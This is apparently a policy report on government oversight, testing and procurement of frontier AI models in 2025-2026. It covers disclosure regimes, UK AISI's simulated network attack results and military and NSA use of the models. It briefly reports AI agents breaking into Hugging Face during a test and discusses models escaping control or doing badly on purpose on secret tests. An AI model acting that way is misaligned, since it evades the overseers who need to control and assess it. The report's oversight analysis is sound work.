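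Two groups cooperate when they share goals and one has something the other lacks, such as money or expertise. They come into conflict when their goals differ and at least one can obstruct the other. In Leung's model, the balance between cooperation and conflict shifts as a technology matures. The state pays for much of the early research, when nobody knows whether it will make money. Private investors arrive once commercial uses appear, and firms then overtake the state in funding and technical skill. Later a few large firms dominate the market, and disputes with the state become more serious, often after an accident or misuse. By then the state has less expertise of its own but more occasion to legislate.

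Leung checked this account against the three histories:

| Did this grow as the technology matured? | Aerospace | Biotechnology | Cryptography |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state's dependence on firms' products | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The state's efforts to stop firms spreading the technology | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The state's efforts to stop researchers spreading knowledge | No | Yes | Yes |
| Public backlash against firms that sell to the state | No | No | Yes |
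| Clashes between researchers and firms over ethics | No | Yes | No |

Aerospace began as a defence technology, and the state remained its main customer. Even newer companies such as SpaceX and Blue Origin compete for contracts from NASA, the US space agency. The public expected these firms to work for the government and did not object when they did. Because the firms depended on the state, it had a lot of power over them and could impose export controls on satellites against their wishes.

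Biotechnology began as a civilian field. The government funded much of the early research but did not direct it closely, and an international ban on biological weapons discouraged military investment for decades. Concern about bioterrorism later led Congress to restrict foreign researchers' access to sensitive work. Scientists and companies also argued over patents, including whether companies should be able to patent the results of the Human Genome Project.

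The conflict was sharpest in cryptography. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had developed codes in secret and did not want academics to publish better ones. It pressed researchers to withdraw papers and covertly lobbied for weaker encryption standards. The government also used the Invention Secrecy Act to seize patents. Most researchers sided with the firms against the government. Later, Apple and Google, which depend on ordinary consumers, publicly refused to give the NSA user data, while less visible service providers cooperated.

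Frontier AI has civilian funding, like biotechnology, and is important to intelligence agencies, like cryptography. Unlike aerospace companies, AI developers have millions of private customers, so a government cannot control them simply by being their biggest buyer.

Leung predicted that the state would restrict AI firms more over time, especially through export controls, and would press them to serve national defence. Export controls on AI chips support this prediction, though they mainly affect chip companies rather than developers. She also expected AI firms to split into those that refused on ethical grounds to work with the state and those that had no such objection. But Anthropic fit neither group, because it put its model into classified systems while refusing two military uses.

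Her most surprising prediction, made only a year after the Maven protest, was that researchers would lose influence. The evidence so far is mixed. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*. His warning received a lot of attention, but the Google employees achieved much more in 2018.

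Leung's three cases all come from the United States, and she refined her model partly in response to them, so the model's good fit with those cases is not an independent test of it. She also assumed that firms want to spread a technology and that the state wants to hold it back. In September 2026, several developers asked for the opposite arrangement.

### The dispute over pace in September 2026

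On 12 September, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He warned that within six to twelve months AI could coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. He also worried that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems.

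Amodei wanted the leading developers to accept outside scrutiny and slow down together, so that safety research could catch up. He asked for common standards among companies in democratic countries and for agreements with China that each side could verify. He also wanted tighter chip controls and better protection against theft, so that American companies could slow down without losing their lead, as Hürriyet Daily News reports.

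Part of his case was that governments are slow. Earlier that year, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei had compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. He wrote that in only four years, models had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

Altman and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, agreed with the call for a slowdown. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also indicated support. Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators examine their safety work.

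Trump rejected calls to slow AI development. During a trip to Ireland on 13 September, he blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that he said would not happen, according to Duster's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). He said that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it there, because "Whoever wins AI, wins". The next day he phoned Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who was speaking at a conference in Los Angeles, and told the audience that the fears were a hoax. He accepted a need for "some regulation", according to Mejor Informado's *Trump ignora llamados a frenar la IA*, but argued that the government already had enough power over AI companies.

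Other politicians were divided. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, warned that rushed rules could help China, but wanted to meet industry leaders and agree on safeguards. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, called for immediate action, and Representative Ro Khanna wanted a full pause on self-improving AI. Chinese state media called the proposal an American containment strategy, and European governments said halting AI was not an option, as Hsiao (2026) reported in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*.

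Trump and Amodei both wanted the United States to stay ahead of China. They disagreed about whether it could do so while slowing down, and about how much protection a lead provides. Trump's argument is strongest against a slowdown that binds only American companies. A Chinese developer could use the time to catch up, and nobody has shown that either country could reliably check what the other was training. Amodei proposed tightening chip controls first, but those controls make China less likely to trust an agreement.

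A lead over China does much less to prevent developers from losing control of their own systems, which is the danger Amodei described. If the main risk comes from American systems like the agents that broke into Hugging Face, moving faster gives Americans less time to fix them.

### Would the leading developers gain from a slowdown?

David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, thought the developers were acting in their own interest. He said Amodei's proposal looked like "regulatory capture", which happens when an industry gets rules that serve it rather than the public. Rules that are expensive to follow would hurt small companies most and could protect the current leaders. Sacks also pointed out that developers could face huge lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. He argued that developers who were frightened of their own unreleased models could slow down without anyone's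 permission.

The Straits Times also quotes Trump asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. His objection fits poorly with Sacks's, because the same rules can hardly both bankrupt the leading developers and secure their dominance.

Whether the leading developers would gain depends on the rules. If every company needed an expensive licence, established developers could pay for it more easily than new ones. But if the rules slowed only the most capable models, they would mainly restrict the leaders and give everyone else time to catch up. Amodei's proposal would both help and hurt Anthropic. Slowing the frontier would reduce its lead over smaller American competitors, while tighter chip controls would protect it from Chinese ones.

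Sacks is right that a single company can act without permission, as Anthropic did with Mythos. But a company that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to competitors that keep going, and the technology may arrive just as soon. An agreement between companies to slow down could break antitrust law, so they might need the government's permission to act together.

Self-interest doesn't prove that the warnings are wrong, and Sacks's allies have interests too. Huang dismisses the risks as overblown, and his company sells more chips when developers train more models. It makes more sense to judge the proposal by its likely effects than by the motives of its supporters and opponents.

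### Reckless firms and cautious states?

Many people picture AI companies as reckless and governments as cautious, with good reason, since a company can keep the profits from a risky product while other people suffer much of the harm. In September 2026 the two seemed to have switched positions, but three months earlier the US government had restricted Claude Fable 5 over a possible way around its safeguards that Anthropic considered a limited problem.

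Both sides were cautious about only some things. The government was willing to hold back a product it thought was dangerous, but not to slow the whole American industry, because that might help China. The developers, after years of racing one another, asked for a general slowdown that would include their competitors. In Ding and Dafoe's formula, a state has a reason to restrain a technology when its externality is large and a reason to hurry when rivalry is strong.

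Trump signed the White House Accord at the end of September. It covers internal controls and outside audits, so he accepted a voluntary version of the scrutiny Amodei had asked for, but he still refused to slow the industry down.

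## How does a government find out what the models can do?

Developers start learning what a model can do before officials do, because their staff watch it improve during training, test it, and often use it in their own work before any customer can. Outsiders normally see only the finished product, with safeguards that make the model refuse dangerous requests. Testers can learn very little from a refusal about whether the model could have done the task.

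Models that a company uses only internally are the hardest for a government to learn about. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points out that such a model can be dangerous long before anyone sells it. Thieves could steal its weights, employees could misuse it, and a capable enough model might escape its developer's control before training had finished. A rule that takes effect only when a company releases a model comes too late to prevent any of these. The OpenAI agents, for example, were taking part in a test when they broke into Hugging Face.

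Governments have tried several ways to close this gap.

| Arrangement | What the developer discloses | When | To whom | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order of 2023 (revoked) | Training plans, protection of weights, test results, large computing clusters | Continually, including before training | US Commerce Department | Yes |
| CAISI and UK AISI agreements | Access to the model itself | Before and after release | The testing body | No |
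| Trump's order of June 2026 | Access to models with advanced hacking ability | Up to 30 days before "trusted partners" get the model | US security agencies | No |
| EU AI Act | Technical documents and, on demand, access | Mostly from release onward | European Commission | Yes |
| California's law on frontier AI | Incidents and summaries of risks from internal use | Within 15 days for incidents, about every three months for summaries | State emergency office | Yes |
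| White House Accord | Audit results | After each audit | The company's own board | No |

### Biden's reporting rules

Executive Order 14110 used the Defense Production Act to make companies report to the Commerce Department. According to the order's text in the Federal Register (2023), this requirement applied to any company that was developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed that it intended to. The company had to report its current and planned training, how it protected that training from attack, who owned and held the model weights, and how it guarded them. Until the government wrote its own testing guidance, the company also had to report any tests it had run on whether the model could copy itself or make it easier to build biological weapons, find software flaws or manipulate events.

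The order used compute to decide which models companies had to report on. The starting threshold was 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) in total during training, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological data such as genetic sequences. Owners of large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' location and computing power. This applied to a cluster if its chips were in a single data centre, were linked by very fast connections, and could theoretically perform 10²⁰ operations a second.

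At full theoretical speed, a cluster at the minimum size threshold would need 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days, to train a model that reached the reporting threshold. Real training runs are less efficient, and at 40% of theoretical speed the same run would take about 29 days. A government that knew where these clusters were would therefore know most of the places where such a model could be trained.

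Compute has a big advantage as a trigger, because a company knows roughly how much it will use before training begins, when nobody can yet measure the model's abilities. But compute is only a rough guide to ability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimated that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold, so the rule would not have covered even the best-known model of 2023. DeepSeek's R1, which alarmed Washington, was built on a model that probably took less than a twentieth of the threshold to train.

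The bigger weakness was that companies chose their own tests. As Hastings-Woodhouse notes, the order never required a company to run a specific evaluation or to report that a particular ability had appeared. A company that had not looked for a dangerous ability had nothing to report about it. The Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

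### CAISI and UK AISI

A testing body can examine the model itself instead of relying on a company's description. CAISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in 2024. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* (Tom's Hardware) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated theirs to match the administration's priorities.

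By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released. Developers often gave it versions with weaker safeguards or none. This lets testers measure what a model can do if an attacker gets past its safeguards or steals its weights. The agreements also allow tests on classified systems, and experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce.

CAISI has a much weaker position inside its own government. No law establishes it, and bills to do so had not passed when the new agreements were announced. Its director Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost the job after four days. According to Tom's Hardware, he had moved across the country and given up Anthropic shares to take it, but White House officials worried about his ties to Anthropic. The Cairo Review reports that the Commerce Department took down its web page on the new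 agreements soon after publishing it. In June the White House restricted CAISI's work, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting.

UK AISI also depends on developers' consent, since British law gives it no power to demand access to a model. It has tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind before release. Most of the leading developers are American, so Britain needs the cooperation of foreign companies and, indirectly, of the US government. If the US government decided a new model was too sensitive to share, UK AISI could probably do little about it.

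The British body is much better funded. It has reported a budget of about £66 million a year, or a little under $90 million, and more than 100 technical staff. Estimates of CAISI's budget vary:

- *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of the House of Representatives asked colleagues in charge of spending for more money, puts it at $10 million.
- NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026), from the standards agency that houses CAISI, gives $11 million and proposes $28 million for the next financial year.
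- The Institute for Progress, a think tank, gives an operating budget of $15 million. IFP argues that this is too little for the work the administration has assigned to CAISI.

The figures may count different things, but they all give UK AISI roughly six to nine times as much money as CAISI. Even with $28 million, CAISI would have about a third of the British budget. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House hearing in January 2026 that CAISI could benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop. Assuming each employee costs $200,000, a $10 million budget would pay for 50 people and leave nothing for compute.

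### A simulated attack on a company

UK AISI's work on hacking is a good example of what state testing can achieve. The institute built a cyber range called The Last Ones, a simulated company network that a model can attack without hurting anyone. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and each step depends on what the attacker has already found or broken into. UK AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish.

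The range tests whether a model can carry out a long attack, which short puzzles cannot do. A model may be very good at finding a single flaw but lose track of stolen passwords or its goal over many steps. Testers can also count how many steps a model completes, so even a failed attempt gives them useful information.

In its first report on Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, UK AISI said that the model had completed all 32 steps of the attack in three of ten attempts. No model had done so before. Mythos averaged 22 steps, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model. Later that month, UK AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed all the steps in two of ten attempts.

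Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models. By a standard calculation, three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and two in ten with a rate from about 3% to 56%. The results show that both models could carry out the full attack at least sometimes. For a government, GPT-5.5's result was perhaps more important, because it meant that holding back Mythos would not keep this ability with one company for long.

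The range was easier than many real targets. It had no security staff or software to stop an attack, and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. The testers also told the models to attack and gave them a way into the network. The results therefore support the claim that Mythos could take over a small, poorly defended network, but they can't show that it would succeed against a well-defended bank. However, a model may do better with more computing time or better tools, so a failed test is weak evidence that it lacks an ability.

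Government testers gave other governments and companies a reason to take Anthropic's warning seriously without relying on Anthropic's word, though the testers could do this only because Anthropic had given them access.

### The June 2026 order

Mythos also led the White House to return to pre-release testing. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026 (full text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The order focuses on hacking. It required several agencies, led by the Treasury and the departments responsible for defence and homeland security, to set up a testing scheme within 60 days.

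The scheme works in roughly this order:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model".
2. The government assesses the model's hacking ability with a classified benchmark, a set of tests that it keeps secret. The NSA's director decides whether the model is above the threshold, after consulting other officials.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
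4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They could include companies that run critical infrastructure and need time to repair their systems.

The order's 30-day window is measured from the planned release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe it as a window before public release, which may come much later. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer could offer a week and still follow the order.

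An earlier draft, from May, allowed up to 90 days, while some people in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Thirty days is enough time to run a test like UK AISI's many times, but probably not to repair the flaws a model like Mythos could find, since hospitals and water companies often take months to update their software.

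The order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licences, permits or prior government clearance for new models. The Cairo Review calls the result "state access without formal state control". It also reports that several AI executives believe the government now expects early access and regular consultation before major launches, though the law requires neither.

The order leaves two large gaps in what the government can see. First, the benchmark covers hacking, so a model could be very helpful to someone making a biological weapon and still fall below the threshold. CAISI tests for biological and chemical risks, but the order never mentions CAISI and brings in the Commerce Department only as an adviser. Second, a developer may ask about a model at any stage, but the 30-day window depends on a planned release, so it may never apply to a model that a company keeps for its own research.

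Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order, according to Newsday. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, also supported it but complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* makes a similar point. Trump's order only partly restores Biden's, however. Biden's required companies to hand over information but gave the government no right to test their models, while Trump's sets up voluntary government access to the models themselves.

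### A secret framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework on schedule at the beginning of August. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, according to The Next Web's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). The government classified the benchmarks and thresholds but not the framework itself, which the White House nevertheless decided not to publish.

Axios reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) that only participating companies would get the details of the White House's framework for testing AI models. Forlini (2026) reported the same in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, on the day that officials went through the framework with the industry. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

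There are good reasons to keep the tests secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them, or to do well if it wanted to advertise the result. Hostile states could also learn from the threshold what the NSA considers dangerous. These reasons don't apply to the rest of the framework, including how long the agencies may keep a model, who may use it and what happens if the company disagrees with the result.

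Secrecy also prevents Congress, independent researchers and American allies from checking whether the testing is any good. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the participants, so the companies being tested know the rules while almost nobody else does. The article also says that the framework appears, from leaks to the press, to omit many of the main concerns about AI safety, but outsiders can't confirm or refute this while the text is secret.

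### Information that companies must provide

The European Union has the strongest formal powers. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of Biden's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

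The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026 and made requests for information that month. It can demand documents and, if those are not enough, access to the model for its own evaluation. A developer that refuses, or gives misleading answers, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The EU AI Act mainly covers models that a company puts on the European market, so a model that an American developer uses only internally mostly falls outside it. The Commission also has to find people who can understand what companies send it. A company can comply by sending thousands of pages that a small team has little chance of reading before the next model comes out.

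In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition, has opened an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. An FTC official confirmed the inquiry to Reuters on 30 September 2026. The FTC can issue civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas, and ask a court to enforce them. It can use these to obtain emails and internal test results that no company would volunteer. But in an investigation the FTC usually looks for past violations of consumer or competition law, so this is a slow way to learn about a dangerous new ability.

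California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, does more about internal use. It kept Biden's threshold of 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Normally every three months, these companies must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury.

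The California law has the same weakness as Biden's order, which is that developers largely decide how to assess the risks. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is also small for companies that spend billions on chips. The reports go to an office that normally deals with earthquakes and wildfires. It has neither the NSA's secret intelligence nor CAISI's access to models, so it may not recognise a worrying summary.

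New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois requires safety audits, and California passed further laws in October 2026 to check the qualifications of AI auditors, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Congress was considering the FRONTIER Act, which would put similar duties into federal law. Until Congress passes such a law, the federal government may learn less from its own compulsory rules than California does.

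### The White House Accord

On the day Trump signed the White House Accord, Vice President JD Vance spoke in favour of working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. The one-page accord follows that approach. Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI promised four layers of control:

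- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, both during training and after release
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The first item is unusually useful in theory because it covers training, when Trump's June order may not apply. But in the passages that The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes at length, the audit reports go to the company's board, and no one is required to send the government a copy. The government could learn about a danger only if the company chose to tell it or another law required a report.

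On 3 December 2026 members of the Super Intelligence Force met the companies and set the first deadlines. CNA reports that the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and to announce by then how they would put the internal controls in place. They promised minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet by then to review compliance.

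These milestones make the accord easier to check, since a journalist can ask a company on 1 January for the name of its auditor. But meeting them is weak evidence that the audit is good. An auditor who sees only a company's written procedures could approve them without testing a model. The company also pays the auditor and can hire a different one next year, and nobody has to publish the results.

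At the same meeting, officials and companies repeated the government's view that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank accounts and private messages, "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". That may well be correct, but outsiders received only the conclusion. Officials who wanted to avoid a panic could have said the same thing after a worrying assessment.

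The accord also covers a different group of companies than CAISI's agreements do. Microsoft agreed in May to let CAISI test its models but did not sign the accord. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but were not among the five companies that had CAISI agreements at the time. Crowell & Moring adds that the companies' plan to meet regularly and set standards could raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

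### Should access be voluntary or compulsory?

The best argument for voluntary access is that testers need help as well as information. A useful test may require special software, a version of the model without safeguards, and engineers who can explain a strange result. A law that requires all of this is difficult to write, and a company that fears a fine may have its lawyers hand over only what the law demands.

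American experience partly supports this argument. Under Biden's compulsory rules, companies reported on tests they had chosen, while CAISI's voluntary agreements gave officials access to the models. Anthropic renegotiated its agreement with CAISI while fighting the Pentagon in court, so cooperation can survive a serious dispute with another part of the government.

But a voluntary scheme is least reliable when the government most needs it. A developer that finds something alarming just before an expensive launch has a strong reason to delay telling anyone. A new company, or one with a reckless owner, may never join. Testers who depend on a developer's invitation also have a reason to avoid embarrassing that developer, although there is no public evidence that CAISI or UK AISI has softened a result to do so.

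Voluntary arrangements can also end suddenly, and they may be less voluntary than they look. If executives believe officials expect early access, a company that refuses has to worry about its government contracts, permits and export licences. A law could protect developers by limiting how long the state may keep a model, who may see it and what officials may do with it, whereas a company has few ways to object under an informal arrangement.

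Governments could reasonably require companies to report simple facts and rely on cooperation for detailed testing. A company can easily report that it has started a large training run, begun using a new model internally or lost control of an agent. It needs little goodwill to do so, and officials can use the reports to decide where to look. They could then ask to test the model, while keeping a legal power to demand access in reserve, much as the European Commission does.

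Hastings-Woodhouse suggests triggers for such reports. They were designed for a hypothetical government-run AI project but would also work for private developers. Staff would report at regular intervals, and also whenever a model's effective compute had grown by a set amount or the model showed an ability on an agreed list. Effective compute counts improvements in training methods as well as raw computing power. In 2025, OpenAI already ran its own tests after every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic after a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind after a sixfold one.

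Urgent warnings need a faster route than a quarterly form. In 1959 the US government set up a system called CRITIC to send urgent intelligence to the president and other senior officials. In its first year, it cut the delivery time for critical intelligence to the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour, according to a declassified report that Hastings-Woodhouse cites. A developer could use a similar system to report that its agents had broken out of a test. Someone in government would still have to understand the message and know how to respond.

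## How do governments obtain frontier models, and what do they use them for?

Testers may need a model for only a few weeks, but an agency that wants to use one every day needs a contract, a secure system to run it on, and someone to maintain it. US agencies get commercial models in three main ways: through a direct contract with the developer, through a government-approved cloud service, or through a contractor's software with the model built in.

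### Three routes into government

On 14 July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which later became the Super Intelligence Office, announced direct contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (CDAO, 2025). Each contract was worth up to $200 million, though actual spending may be much lower, and paid for work on AI agents for military, intelligence and office tasks. *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* (Bowden, 2025) reports that the contracts ran for two years. Even the full $800 million would be less than 0.3% of the private money that went into US AI companies that year, so the developers could afford to lose these contracts.

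The second route is through cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose data centres the government has already approved for certain kinds of information. Civilian agencies rely on a programme called FedRAMP, which reviews a service's security once so that each agency doesn't have to repeat the review. The Pentagon has its own scale of Impact Levels. Level 5 covers sensitive but unclassified information, and level 6 covers information classified as secret. Officials call more secret systems "level 7".

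In the third route, the agency buys a contractor's product and may have no contract with the developer. The best-known example is the data company Palantir's Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven. It puts satellite images, drone footage and intelligence reports in one place. The Army awarded Palantir a $480 million contract for it in 2024, and the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling to about $1.3 billion a year later. Claude entered the Pentagon's classified systems in late 2024 through a partnership between Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon.

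### What changes on a classified network

When customers use a model over the internet, its developer can watch for misuse, replace the model overnight or close an account. Classified networks have no connection to the public internet, so a copy of the model has to run inside them. Palantir hosted Claude on the military's secure networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*

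This arrangement leaves the developer with little knowledge of how officers use its model. In a court filing in March 2026, Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's government business, said that the company could not see what military users typed into Claude or switch the model off remotely. Updates needed approval from the government and its cloud provider. Anthropic had an interest in saying this, because the Pentagon had argued that the company might interfere with its systems during a war, but such limits would also be expected on a network cut off from the internet. In June, Amodei told Bloomberg that Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which Amnesty International said had killed 156 people.

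The developer can still refuse to supply new versions or renew the contract. Its training also affects how the model behaves after delivery, because the model will refuse whatever it has learned to refuse, even on a classified network. In June 2025, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a separate set of models for agencies that do classified work. It had trained them to refuse less often when given classified material, and to handle intelligence documents and foreign languages better.

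Updates to classified networks are slow because every change needs a security review. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office could take "months and months and months". A classified network may therefore run an older model than the one available to the public.

### GenAI.mil and the one-dollar deals

The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a website with chatbots for unclassified work, in December 2025. It is meant for more than 3 million soldiers, civilian employees and contractors. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini was the first model on the site and that officials said Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would follow soon. The dispute with Anthropic ended the plan to add Claude. ChatGPT and Grok arrived on 31 August 2026, almost nine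 months after the launch.

ChatGPT reached the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform later than OpenAI had planned. In June the company said ChatGPT would debut there in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). The launch followed months of security testing, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). The NSA and the Pentagon's information systems agency take part in such tests, according to a former defence official whose comments were reported in *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (Military Times, 2026). OpenAI says it does not use data from the platform to train its public models.

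Civilian agencies got models for almost nothing. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for the whole federal government, agreed to a price of $1 per agency for a year of ChatGPT. Anthropic matched the price within a week. Google then charged 47 cents per agency, and xAI charged 42 cents for 18 months.

Those prices didn't cover the cost of running the models. The developers probably accepted the loss for the publicity and in the hope that civil servants would get used to their products. An agency that signs up for $1 doesn't know what it will pay once thousands of its staff rely on the service.

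### What agencies do with the models

Governments publish a lot about using frontier models for office work, but very little about using them for war and espionage. Much of what the public knows about the secret uses comes from anonymous sources.

| Use | Claim | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| Office work | Staff use Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok for planning, logistics and paperwork | Pentagon announcements |
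| Intelligence analysis | Claude summarised large amounts of data | A named former official, with details from unnamed sources |
| Targeting | Claude helped to find and rank targets in Iran | Unnamed sources |
| Targeting | Grok ran in Maven during operations against Iran | A named official, in a court filing |
| Special operations | The military used Claude in the capture of Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's leader | Unnamed sources |
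| Cyber defence | The NSA found flaws in its own systems with Mythos | Press reports |
| Cyber attack | The NSA used Mythos, or prepared to use it, against foreign networks | Unnamed sources |
| Science | National laboratories run OpenAI models | OpenAI and the Energy Department |

The accounts of targeting are fairly consistent. Capital Brief, citing the Washington Post's unnamed sources, reported that Maven, which had Claude built into it, was suggesting and prioritizing targets in Iran. Unnamed sources told the BBC that analysts fed data such as satellite images and drone footage into Claude to identify possible targets, and that officials often used the technology to write one-page briefs for their superiors (the BBC's article is available on MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*).

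Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, has confirmed part of this. In a court filing reported in June 2026, he stated that a government version of Grok had run in Maven during the war. He said the system had supported strikes with more than 2,000 munitions on 2,000 targets in 96 hours, an average of about one target every three minutes. Many teams presumably worked at the same time, so the figure doesn't show how long anyone spent checking a target, but it does suggest that speed was a large part of the attraction.

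Kahn said in March that Claude worked more like a chatbot than an independent agent and had no connection to weapons. But a model that ranks targets can affect who gets killed even if an officer gives every order, particularly if the officer is in a hurry. Kahn worries about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. She expects this risk to rise slightly after a change of model, because people will keep looking for the old model's mistakes while the new one makes different ones.

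Scientific research is much less secret. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for scientists at three laboratories that work on nuclear weapons. Trump expanded such cooperation in November 2025 with the Genesis Mission, a programme run by the Energy Department. The programme is meant to connect the department's supercomputers, research data and AI models in a single platform, and to double the productivity of American research within a decade. In December the department signed agreements with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

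The government has more to offer AI developers through the Genesis Mission than as a buyer of chatbots. Its laboratories hold decades of experimental results that developers cannot get anywhere else, and employ scientists who can tell whether a model's answer is right. The goal of doubling research productivity is hard to take seriously, because there is no accepted way to measure it.

### The NSA and Mythos

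The NSA reportedly used Claude Mythos Preview while the Pentagon, its parent department, was calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Axios first reported this on 19 April, citing two unnamed sources (*Scoop*, 2026). Reuters could not immediately verify the report (*US security agency is using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports*, 2026). A source later told the BBC that Pentagon employees had used Anthropic's tools, including Mythos, throughout the dispute.

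In June the Financial Times, also citing anonymous sources, reported that Anthropic had sent about half a dozen engineers to the NSA to help it use Mythos. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* said that the agency was using Mythos in offensive operations and that its access was exempt from the Pentagon's ban. But *АНБ готує Anthropic Mythos для використання в кіберопераціях*, a Ukrainian summary (Сизов, 2026), said it was unclear whether the model or the engineers were taking part in any hacking. The NSA therefore quite likely had Mythos, but whether it attacked anyone with the model is much less certain.

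Anthropic would see more of its customer through the engineers than it had through Palantir, but secrecy rules would probably stop the engineers from telling most of their colleagues what they saw.

The agency also tested Mythos on its own defences and found several weaknesses, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Hacked the NSA’s Most Sensitive Systems ‘in Hours’* (2026). The headline claims more, but the basic finding is plausible given how well Mythos did in UK AISI's simulated attack.

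The NSA both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones, so it has mixed motives when a model finds a flaw in widely used software. It can tell the manufacturer, which makes everyone safer, or keep quiet and use the flaw against an adversary. Its director also decides which models fall under Trump's June order, so the agency that assesses these models may be one of their keenest users.

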